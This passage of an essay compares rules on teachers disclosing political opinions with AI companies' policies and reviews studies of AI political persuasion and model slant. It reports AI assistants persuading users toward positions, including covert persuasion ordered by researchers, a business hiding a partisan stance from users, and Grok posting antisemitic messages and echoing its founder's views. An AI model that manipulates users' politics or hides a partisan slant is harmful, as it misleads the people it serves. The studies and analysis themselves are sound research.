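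The scheme resembles Dearden and Hand's epistemic criterion, because the assistant answers settled questions and leaves open ones to the user. But Hand wants teachers to bring students to accept a settled answer, whereas OpenAI wants the assistant to give a clear answer without trying to persuade the user. The assistant should give evidence to a user who insists that the Earth is flat, but it has no duty to keep going until the user agrees. That seems appropriate for an adult who can leave the conversation, but not for a student in a geography class.

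OpenAI is also less consistent than Hand about how much space to give each side. It says the assistant should give the strongest case for each position, and allocate attention according to how widely the position is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria can conflict, for example if most people in a country believe that immigrants commit most of its crime but the statistics show otherwise. For a factual claim like this one, the assistant can follow the instruction to rely on the best-supported position, but for a moral claim it may have only acceptance to go on.

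### Genocide, slavery and harder cases

OpenAI makes an exception to withholding opinions for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly state that these are wrong. More generally, it should not invent a second side where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, for example, it should reply "Yes, of course they should!" If asked whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, it should say yes, even though this may offend some people.

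The exception works well for slavery but less well when people dispute what counts as a violation. Many opponents of abortion believe it violates a right to life, while many supporters believe banning it violates a woman's rights. The European Union and the United States are similarly divided over the death penalty. If OpenAI applied the exception whenever one side called something a violation, it would exempt most moral questions from the rule. The exception must therefore apply only where almost nobody disputes that a practice is a violation, so it depends on agreement as well as on reasons. The English guidance also depends partly on agreement, since it lets schools teach "shared principles" as correct.

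### "Do you believe in affirmative action?"

OpenAI gives two acceptable answers to this question. In one, the assistant says it has no opinions on the matter but can present different perspectives, and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it says "I believe that it's a complex topic", summarises the case on each side and asks for the user's view. Mr Ford did much the same when he put the question about rifles back to his class.

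In the first answer, the assistant claims to have no view. A teacher who said this while holding a view would be lying. An assistant's claim is true only if nothing in the model corresponds to an opinion, and it would be misleading if the model reliably favoured one side when forced to choose. The second answer is the safer example to follow for other questions because the assistant doesn't say whether it has a view.

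In another example, a user insists that the assistant must pick a side in a debate or the user will be punished. The assistant flips an imaginary coin and says it landed on "YES", which answers the user without indicating which side has the better arguments. The joke suits a user who is playing a game, but it would be a poor response to somebody who sincerely wanted help judging the arguments. OpenAI also wants the assistant, when pressed like this, to remind users that its reply doesn't necessarily reflect the company's opinion, although the sample reply omits the reminder.

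The assistant should, however, argue for almost any position on request. OpenAI's examples include a case for limiting buildings to three storeys, an argument that Stalin was a good leader that also mentions the millions of deaths, and a reply to "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The assistant isn't disclosing a view here, since it would write the opposite essay for somebody else. English schools allow something similar when pupils take assigned sides in a mock election. But a teacher has to make sure the class also hears the other side, whereas a user who asks for one side may get only that side.

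### What users and businesses can change

OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. Nobody outside the company can override a rule at the "root" or "system" level. Businesses and users can override rules at lower levels, and a business's instructions outrank a user's. The rule on objectivity is at the "user" level, so either can change it, but only by explicit instruction. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), requiring explicit instruction should keep the tone of a conversation from shifting the assistant's stance. A user who merely sounds conservative, for example, should not start to receive conservative answers.

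The same post describes an explicit request for "a different factual stance" as a legitimate use of this power. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) told users that ChatGPT's settings for tone and custom instructions "don't change the facts". The two statements can be consistent if the assistant will write from a mistaken point of view when asked, as a novelist might, but won't otherwise adopt it. A user who set such an instruction months ago and forgot it could still be misled.

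Businesses have more power than users, and the results can be harder to see. In another example about affirmative action, a business has told the assistant to answer as an opponent of the policy. When a user asks for its opinion, the assistant replies with a flat "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI approves of this reply and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The reply imposes a view in McAvoy's sense, because the user isn't told that other views are available. Teachers in England couldn't do this. Visiting speakers couldn't either, because pupils must understand that a speaker's partisan views are contested.

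OpenAI restricts this power in its own products. It has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and ChatGPT must not let outside customisation introduce biases that would stop users from forming informed opinions. People who use ChatGPT directly are therefore better protected than people who use the same model in another company's app.

Under a root-level rule that no instruction can remove, the assistant must not produce content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. It may write a speech for Candidate X, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities or posts that exploit young Britons' economic anxieties. The rule applies even when users ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is leaning towards Candidate X asks the assistant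 to change his mind. The assistant should give general arguments for the other candidate, not ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

This distinction is hard to draw. In OpenAI's example of an acceptable reply, the assistant tells the man what he might find interesting "as a parent with young daughters", which is a kind of tailoring. Teachers routinely adapt examples to their pupils, and no school rule discussed here forbids it. But a teacher can do this only for the 30 or so pupils in a class, whereas an AI assistant could write a different letter to every voter in a city.

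### No topic off limits

OpenAI also tells the assistant never to avoid a topic solely because it is controversial. The company considers refusal a kind of agenda, since it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Critics of neutral teachers made the same complaint, and it is apt here because OpenAI objects to silence about the topic, not to silence about one's own opinion. In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the assistant should describe the protests and massacre of 1989 rather than refuse or talk about the square's cultural importance.

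The commitment goes back to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which says that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model doesn't cause significant harm. But the rule has the lowest level of authority, so context alone can override it. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant doesn't have to discuss abortion. If local law requires omissions, the assistant must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Texas teachers, by contrast, can skip a controversy without telling the class.

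### Users under 18

Teachers' pupils are mostly children, but OpenAI's main announcements don't suggest that an assistant's political rules are stricter for teenagers than for adults. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) summarises them as four commitments: put safety first, encourage support from people offline, neither patronise teenagers nor treat them as adults, and be transparent. The assistant should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, eating disorders and dangerous activities. Politics is not on the list, and the rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers.

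OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that launched in August 2026. OpenAI automatically gives this version to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. It can guide them through homework with questions instead of giving a quick answer, and the updated rules forbid it to imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The announcement sets out no separate rule on political opinions, but the rule about feelings and consciousness could make "I don't have any opinions on that" the more natural reply to a teenager.

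The gap is smaller than it seems for disclosure, because the assistant already withholds its opinions from adults by default. It matters more for advocacy on request. Under the general rules, a 14-year-old who types "Change my mind" about taxes would get a one-sided argument. Under the English guidance, schools should consider whether younger pupils can tell a contested view from a fact, and OpenAI could reasonably instruct its assistant to add the other side for users of that age.

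### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with opposing politics and is expected to be reticent. By default, Claude should use neutral language, give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked directly, Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. That answer is closer to what an honest teacher would say than OpenAI's "I don't have any opinions" is.

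The constitution limits this reticence to questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic therefore comes closer than OpenAI to an explicit epistemic criterion. Businesses can adjust the defaults within limits Anthropic sets.

Google's published approach to its Gemini app also favours withholding opinions. If a user asks for an opinion without sharing their own, Gemini should respond with a range of views. Google went further in early 2024, with elections due in many countries, and restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer. When users asked about candidates, Gemini suggested trying Google Search. In Thomas Kelly's terms, Google applied exclusive neutrality to elections and neutral impartiality to other issues. The restriction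 reduced the risk of false information about voting, but it also kept Gemini from explaining where candidates stood.

By contrast, xAI's published instructions for Grok have encouraged it to share opinions. In July 2025 the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Users then noticed that Grok sometimes looked up the views of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, before answering questions on controversial issues. In response, xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and, if asked about such preferences, to give "your own reasoned perspective". It also told Grok to consult sources representing all sides.

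On paper, this is closer to committed impartiality than the other companies' rules, because it lets Grok state a view as well as search for rival ones. But committed impartiality also requires the speaker to present opponents' arguments fairly in the reply itself, which a system doesn't do if it reads all sides and then reports only its own conclusion. Such rules can also change quickly. xAI changed Grok's instructions on politics more than once in a month, whereas English schools have had the same wording on balance for three decades.

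### What the US government will buy

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy on factual questions and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't favour what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion.

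The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. An assistant that gave an opinion on affirmative action when asked might therefore comply, while one that followed a hidden instruction to oppose it probably would not. This distinction is sensible, and it is stricter than OpenAI's rule for businesses. But the order singles out one side's ideas as dogma, which gives companies a reason to worry more about bias towards that side than towards the other.

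In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. The order doesn't regulate what contractors sell to the public. But a contractor might prefer to train one model for everybody, and then the government's terms would affect ordinary users too.

### AI tutors in the classroom

The duties of a school in England probably still apply when it uses software to teach. The Department for Education applies them to any teaching that a school arranges, including sessions by outside organisations, and holds schools responsible for what those organisations tell pupils. By the same reasoning, the duties would cover an AI tutor that a teacher uses in a lesson or sets for homework. This is an inference, because sections 406 and 407 don't mention software and the department's guidance first appeared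 nine months before ChatGPT. But section 407 applies whenever political issues come to the attention of pupils at school, whoever or whatever raises them.

The duty falls on the school, not the AI company. Teachers should review resources thoroughly before using them, which is possible with a worksheet but not with replies an assistant has yet to write. A school could instead test likely questions, check the tutoring company's instructions to the model, and read some of the conversations afterwards. If the AI tutor gave a one-sided answer, the teacher could cover the other side in the next lesson, as the department recommends after a visiting speaker gives a partisan talk. These rules do not cover a pupil who asks an assistant about politics at home, on a personal account and for no school purpose. OpenAI designed ChatGPT for Teens for that setting.

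American law is less clear. Texas's law regulates teachers who choose to discuss a controversy, and a chatbot isn't a teacher. But a school district can decide which AI tutor to use and how to configure it, just as it can choose a textbook, and under *Mayer* it could stop teachers from using an AI tutor at all.

The table gives the position for each rule when nobody has changed the defaults.

| Rule | Disclosing a view | Advocating it | One-sided coverage | Discussing the topic |
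|---|---|---|---|---|
| English law and guidance | Allowed with care | Forbidden for partisan views | Schools must take reasonable steps to prevent it | Allowed |
| Beutelsbach Consensus | Allowed | Forbidden if it overwhelms pupils | Forbidden on controversial issues | Allowed |
| *Mayer* | Employer may forbid | Employer may forbid | Employer may forbid | Employer may forbid |
| Texas law | Not mentioned, but risky | Forbidden on current controversies | Forbidden on current controversies | Teacher may decline |
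| Florida law | Forbidden if it endorses a listed idea | Forbidden for listed ideas | Forbidden if it promotes a listed idea | Allowed |
| AAUP statements | Allowed if relevant | Allowed if relevant and students can dissent | Allowed if students can dissent | Allowed if relevant |
| OpenAI | Withhold on open moral questions | Only on request, never targeted | Only on request | Should not avoid |
| Anthropic | Generally withhold on contested issues | Only on request | Only on request | Allowed |
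| Google | Give a range of views | No clear rule | Avoid | Allowed, with election limits in 2024 |
| xAI, July 2025 | Allowed | No clear rule | Consult all sides | Allowed |
| US order on federal AI | Allowed if the user prompts it | Forbidden if built in and hidden | Forbidden if built in and hidden | Not mentioned |

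## Whether stated opinions change minds

Stenhouse's neutral chair and the English guidance both rest partly on the factual claim that pupils give a teacher's opinion extra weight. If hearing a trusted speaker's opinion hardly affects what people think, the argument from teachers' authority would be much weaker, although the arguments about grades and public institutions would still apply.

Professors seem to have almost no effect on their students' politics, while a few minutes with an AI assistant can noticeably shift people's opinions. But researchers have studied the two in very different ways. The studies of assistants mostly tested ones that argued for a position, and the best study of professors didn't record what any of them said.

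### Professors and their students' politics

Critics of American universities often say that liberal professors make their students liberal, and some figures seem to support this claim. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched salary records from 33 flagship state universities to voter records. At the average flagship, 41 percent of the faculty were Democrats and 12 percent were Republicans. Among students at one selective flagship who answered its political survey more than once, 61 percent called themselves liberal in their first survey and 69 percent did in their last.

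These figures don't show that the professors caused the change. Liberal students might choose subjects that liberal professors teach, and students might move left for reasons unrelated to lectures. Students moved left or didn't shift in every major, and the shift was no bigger in departments where Democrats taught more of the courses.

To separate instructors' influence from students' own choices, Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course under different instructors. Suppose a Democrat teaches introductory economics one year and a Republican teaches it the next. Both groups of students chose the same course, so if they didn't time their enrolment to get a professor with particular politics, they should be alike except for who taught them. A later difference in their politics would then probably come from the instructor.

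The assumption about timing is reasonable because most courses had only one section per semester, so a student who wanted a different professor would usually have had to wait, and many introductory courses are prerequisites for later ones. Students who got Democratic professors also looked almost the same beforehand as those who didn't, including in their politics. The researchers left out advanced courses, where students have more choice, and adjusted for students' earlier politics and the instructor's gender and rank, among other things. The final sample had 43,321 students who entered between 2010 and 2018. The outcome was each student's party, if any, in voter records at the end of college.

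In a simple comparison, students in a course taught by a Democrat were 0.6 percentage points more likely to end up as Democrats. The gap disappeared once the researchers compared students within the same field. In the full analysis, each extra course taught by a Democrat made students 0.12 points less likely to become Democrats, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The study found no effect, and it was large enough to rule out all but tiny average effects. With 95 percent confidence, taking 3.2 more introductory and intermediate courses with Democrats (one standard deviation) raised a student's chance of becoming a Democrat by no more than 0.46 percentage points. That is about 22 students in an entering class of roughly 4,800.

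The average could still hide an effect on the students who are easiest to persuade. Among students who arrived as moderates, taking 3.2 more courses with Democrats was associated with a 2.6-point rise in the chance of becoming a Democrat. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but there were only 3,501 moderates, and the margin of error includes an effect about twice as large. So the study is much less reassuring about moderates than about students in general.

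The humanities and social sciences showed signs of a slight backlash. Taking 1.7 more courses taught by Democrats in these fields raised the chance of becoming a Republican by about 0.6 points, mainly among students who arrived as conservatives. Mr Leander's student, who said that one-sided lessons had made him more of a Republican, would fit this pattern. But the effect shrank and mostly lost its statistical significance when the researchers added advanced courses, so it may be due to chance.

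Classmates seem to matter more than professors. When the share of liberals among a student's classmates was ten percentage points higher, the student was 0.5 points more likely to become a Democrat and 0.26 points less likely to become a Republican. These effects were also small, but statistically significant. Students also said they discussed politics more often outside class than in it. Peer influence complicates the case for a neutral chair, because pupils whose teacher withholds an opinion still hear one another's, and in a class where nearly everyone agrees, they may hear only the majority's.

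### What a professor's party leaves out

Party membership is a poor substitute for a record of what professors said. A Democrat who teaches statistics may never mention politics, and one who teaches political theory may withhold every opinion, as Harry Brighouse does. Averaging them with professors who do share their opinions could hide an effect. The 0.46-point limit is about 0.14 points per course. If only one Democratic instructor in ten stated political views, and the other nine had no influence, each one who did could raise a student's chance of becoming a Democrat by about 1.4 points, or one student in a lecture course of 70, without exceeding that limit.

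Baum and colleagues partly checked for this by looking separately at instructors who had donated to political campaigns and so might be more inclined to talk about politics. They found no effect among these instructors either. Democratic instructors were also hardly more likely than colleagues teaching the same course to put liberal topics in the course description, though two professors can discuss the same topic very differently.

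Party registration is also an imprecise measure of what students think. A student could adopt a professor's opinion on the rifle ban and remain a Republican. Many people don't update their registration for years, although the researchers still found no liberalising effect when they followed the earlier cohorts to age 25. The students were adults at a selective university, and a 14-year-old who has never heard the other side of an issue may respond differently.

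So the study is good evidence against professors converting students to their party, but it provides much less evidence about whether Mr Ford's pupils would move towards his view of the ban if he told them.

### What students say

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy's study for *The Political Classroom* followed 1,001 high-school students between 2005 and 2009. In Michigan Public's *Politics In The Classroom*, an interview about the book, Hess said that the students distinguished very clearly between teachers who shared a view and teachers who pushed one, and disliked being pushed. The study found no evidence of teachers trying to indoctrinate their students.

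This suggests that students don't experience all disclosure as pressure, but it is weaker evidence about whether disclosure changes their opinions. Students can report that a teacher pushed them, but they may not know where their opinions came from. A student who came to oppose the rifle ban after hearing Mr Ford might sincerely give the Second Amendment as the reason.

Surveys about bias in schools have a similar weakness. *Perceptions of US public schools' political leanings* (Anglum and Manion, 2025) reports a May 2024 poll of 857 American high-school students, 67 percent of whom said that public schools tend to promote neutral or balanced political views. Liberal and conservative students gave similar answers, which counts against the idea that schools are openly partisan. But students who accepted Ms Wishner's remark about the economy as fact would probably call her lessons balanced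 too.

Matthew Mayhew, Alyssa Rockenbach and their colleagues asked 3,486 college seniors more directly about pressure. According to Inside Higher Ed, 49 percent said their professors expressed liberal views "frequently" or "all the time", while 10 percent said they often felt pressure to align with their professors' politics. Half of the students who felt pressure changed their political leaning during college, slightly more than among the rest. About 30 percent of each group became more liberal. The only apparent effect of pressure was to move students slightly to the right.

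Students who feel pressure may differ from other students in many ways, so the comparison can't establish what the pressure did. The sociologist Amy Binder also pointed out that "pressure" could mean writing an exam to please the professor, which isn't a change of mind, or changing one's politics. Still, the 49 percent figure suggests that students elsewhere often notice their professors' politics, so it's hard to believe that the professors in the study of party membership had no effect simply because they all kept quiet.

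### Assistants told to persuade

Experiments with AI assistants can be much better controlled, because researchers can decide what an assistant should argue and randomly assign people to talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade the participants, who rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

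The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by about 9 points on a scale of agreement, which doesn't mean that 9 percent of people changed sides. Among people who started out disagreeing, the average shift was about 15 points. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points overall.

A month after a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect. That is a strong result by the standards of political persuasion.

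Shifts were smaller in a study of real elections that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature*. They assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the model slightly strengthened the preferences of people who already favoured its candidate and had a larger effect on those who didn't. Rand told Scientific American that the overall shift was "on the order of a couple of percentage points", bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report shifts of up to about four points after conversations of about six minutes. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing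 facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people moved towards their less preferred candidate in all three countries.

The model in the election experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try, so people don't automatically discount a speaker whose purpose they know. This counts against Journell's hope that students will allow for a bias once they are aware of it. But a general warning may help, judging by the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). In that project, some participants read a warning before the conversation, and in one study another group also learned the model's particular motive.

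It's less clear whether assistants persuade better than people do. In an experiment with 5,198 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no distinguishable difference between a chatbot and a video of a human advocate, both arguing for immigration, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage for AI. Both studies compared AI with strangers, on video or in text, so neither shows whether an assistant has more influence than a teacher whom pupils have known for a year.

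### Facts do most of the work

Hackenburg and his colleagues also tried to find out why the models were persuasive by randomly assigning them different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying as much information as possible. Supplying information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more. Giving the model personal details about the listener added less than one point.

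About 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the figure fell to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. The falsehoods don't seem to explain why people were persuaded, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The models probably kept making claims after they ran out of good evidence.

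Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. Even if Hackenburg's team is right, reading a short message had most of the effect of a conversation.

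*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, comes closer to separating the effect of facts from the effect of an instruction to persuade. In one version, the researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade but let it provide relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by about 12 points, much the same as when the AI was told to persuade. The only version that did credibly worse than the standard one was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

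Conspiracy theories are mostly settled questions, with nearly all the facts on one side, so the result may not carry over to the rifle ban. If it does, an assistant that follows a rule against sharing opinions and only describes the evidence can still change people's minds, and may change them more than an assistant that gives a one-sentence opinion with no evidence. A teacher would hope for this on a question with good evidence, but on an open question the effect depends heavily on which facts the assistant selects.

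### Slanted help and passing remarks

People who use an assistant for help with a task may never ask it to argue with them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with 299 Democrats and Republicans. Each used a liberal, a conservative or a neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing that it might be biased. In one task they learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

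Participants often moved towards the model's side, even when they belonged to the opposite party. In the budget task, Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education by 5 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were affected about as much as those who didn't.

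The neutral model also moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, so much that the liberal model moved them no further. Learning about an unfamiliar policy can change someone's mind about it, even when the explanation is neutral.

Only about 6 percent of participants asked for the model's opinion when they were learning about a topic, and most began by asking what the topic was. In the budget task, 48 percent asked for its opinion. People may be much more likely to want an opinion when they have a decision to make, which is roughly the position of someone about to vote.

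But the biased models also slanted the information and advice they gave, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from any opinions they stated.

The most realistic test so far lasted eight weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to raise the subject only in passing, when it fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

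The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hints, which moved them by 0.034. As a rough illustration, Velez and colleagues treated one question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved 21 percent of votes in the intended direction, while the hints moved 1 percent, too little to distinguish from zero.

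One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, 40 percent of participants in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments. The passages that mentioned basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

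This is good evidence that an assistant's occasional asides have little influence. It's also the closest thing to a field test of political opinions seeping into an assistant's answers, although here the hints were deliberate. A user who asks "what do you think?" is in a different position, because they want the answer and pay attention to it. The hints may have had little effect partly because nobody had asked for them.

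However, people do not often ask AI assistants for voting recommendations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that such requests made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the US midterm elections. That can still be many people, because the total number of conversations is huge.

### Two kinds of evidence

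These studies differ too much to show that professors are harmless and assistants are dangerous. The study of professors measured the effect of having an instructor who belongs to a different party. Those instructors may have disclosed their views, advocated them or said nothing about politics, and nobody had told them to change anyone's mind. In most of the AI experiments, every participant in the main group faced an AI that argued hard for one position. A fair comparison would need professors who spent nine minutes with each student, arguing for one policy and supplying fact after fact, and those professors might well be persuasive too.

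The outcomes differ just as much. Moving someone from 40 to 49 on a scale of support for a policy is easier than persuading them to join another party. The AI researchers usually measured opinions within minutes, when participants could still remember the arguments, while the students had months or years to forget a lecture. A professor could change opinions as much as an assistant does on the day without any effect showing up in voter records.

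Assistants can clearly change political opinions by arguing for a side, and they may also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies with 14,779 British adults in which models asked people to sign real petitions or donate money. These effects give companies a good reason to restrict unrequested advocacy. But the effect of a nine-minute argument doesn't show that disclosing an opinion in one sentence would be similarly persuasive, and the importance of facts in persuasion suggests that it would be much less so.

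### Experiments that come closer

Two experiments come closer to testing the effect of a bare opinion. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated how strongly they agreed with statements of opinion before and after reading short AI comments that agreed or disagreed with them. The comments varied in how many facts and sources they contained, and in tone from hesitant to very confident. Across these statements and a set of factual ones, detailed comments with a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident comments also shifted beliefs, but were less likely to make people switch sides.

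A comment with little detail is fairly close to "I'm against bringing the ban back", and the result suggests that it has less influence than one with reasons attached. But the experiment doesn't compare disclosing an opinion with withholding it, because there was no group in which the AI declined to take a side. The comments also appeared without a balanced explanation beforehand, and participants hadn't asked for them.

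*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) included a balanced chatbot in its study of 83 participants. Among those who talked with it, 31 percent changed their opinion, compared with 33 percent of those whose chatbot agreed with them and 59 percent of those whose chatbot always disagreed. The last figure represents only 16 of 27 people, and a chatbot that disagrees with everything a person says is arguing with them. The 31 percent shows that people can change their minds after a balanced discussion too.

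The agreeing chatbot didn't change more minds than the balanced one, but agreement could have other effects. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) gave 1,000 people assistants with assigned opinions, and people found the assistants that shared their opinions more persuasive. An assistant that discloses a view might therefore mostly make people surer of what they already think. An experiment that counted only changes of side would miss this effect. Brighouse has the same worry about students who learn that their professor agrees with them.

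### Testing a bare opinion

A better experiment would start where the user in the first example started, with a balanced explanation of the rifle ban. Everyone would read the same explanation and then ask the assistant for its opinion. The researchers would decide at random which of these answers each person got:

- The assistant declines to give a view.
- It says in one sentence that it leans towards the ban, or in one sentence that it leans against.
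- It gives one of those views with two reasons.
- It gives the same two reasons without stating a view.

Comparing people who heard "for" with people who heard "against" would show whether an opinion stated without reasons moves listeners towards that opinion. Comparing the last two answers would show whether stating an opinion adds to the persuasive effect of the reasons behind it. If it adds nothing, a rule that lets assistants give one-sided reasons but forbids them to state a conclusion would make little sense.

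The participants should report their opinions and how sure they are, straight away and again a month later. They should also write the best argument they can for the other side, since someone whose opinion hasn't changed may still have stopped thinking about the alternatives. McAvoy trusted Mr Ford's students because they had studied the subject, so the experiment should include an unfamiliar issue as well as gun control.

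Such a study would need to be large. If people's responses on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 after adjusting for their earlier opinions, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between the effects of two answers would take about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 6,300. Hackenburg's team recruited enough people for this, so the cost isn't prohibitive.

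A school version would be harder, since it would be dishonest to have teachers profess opinions they don't hold. Researchers could instead record each teacher's real view in private, then choose at random which teachers disclose it at the end of a unit. If disclosure influences pupils, those whose teachers disclosed should move further toward their teacher's view than those whose teachers didn't. The researchers would have to assign whole classes and recruit many of them, because pupils talk to one another and 30 pupils in one room don't count as 30 separate tests.

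## Whether opinions can be hidden, and what disclosure does to trust

An experiment that told some teachers to disclose their views and others to withhold them would work only if teachers could withhold a view when asked. Many who try to hide their politics still reveal something, and AI assistants can slant an answer without stating an opinion. Journell's argument for disclosure starts from the difficulty of hiding opinions, since an opinion that will come out anyway may do less harm if students know about it. But people who disagree with a disclosed opinion may trust the speaker less or stop saying what they think.

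### Slips that teachers don't remember

A rule against sharing opinions would not have stopped Ms Wishner's aside about Obama's economy, because she thought she was stating a fact. This makes political seepage hard to prevent. McAvoy cites 2007 research by Nancy and Richard Niemi, who found that teachers who make such remarks typically don't recall them and believe they keep their politics out of class. So a school can't find out how often this happens just by asking its teachers.

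Asking the students also doesn't settle whether their teacher is sharing political views. Hess and McAvoy found that students in the same class often disagreed about this, and McAvoy thinks seepage is part of the reason. A Republican student may hear Ms Wishner's remark as bias while another student writes it down as fact. The second student is more likely to be misled and has no reason to report the remark.

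Students also infer opinions that teachers haven't expressed. The silent pupils in Stenhouse's project thought their teacher agreed with the readings because he had handed them out. Even when a teacher withholds a view, students may guess at it and act on the guess.

Still, Mr Ford can easily decline to say what he thinks of the rifle ban whenever a student asks, since he only has to notice the question. He would find it much harder to keep his choice of court cases and his tone of voice from giving anything away. But it may not matter much if a few students work out which way he leans. Ms Wishner's remark did more harm, because students could come away misinformed about the economy.

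### Slanted explanations

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall looked for a similar slant in AI assistants by showing Americans pairs of answers from different models and asking which way they leaned. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments of 24 models on 30 political topics. People saw nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

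These ratings are perceptions, but Democrats as well as Republicans saw a lean towards the Democrats, so the result can't be explained only by Republicans being well to the right of the answers. Some answers may have seemed left-leaning because the evidence favoured the left, but the topics were mostly about trade-offs between values, which evidence alone can't settle.

When the researchers also instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, people rated them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. So developers can remove at least some of the slant with an instruction, but nobody can do the same for a teacher who doesn't know she is letting her opinions show.

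The Washington Post ran a smaller test on newer models in mid-2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how the newspaper put questions from the 2025 study to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

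| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

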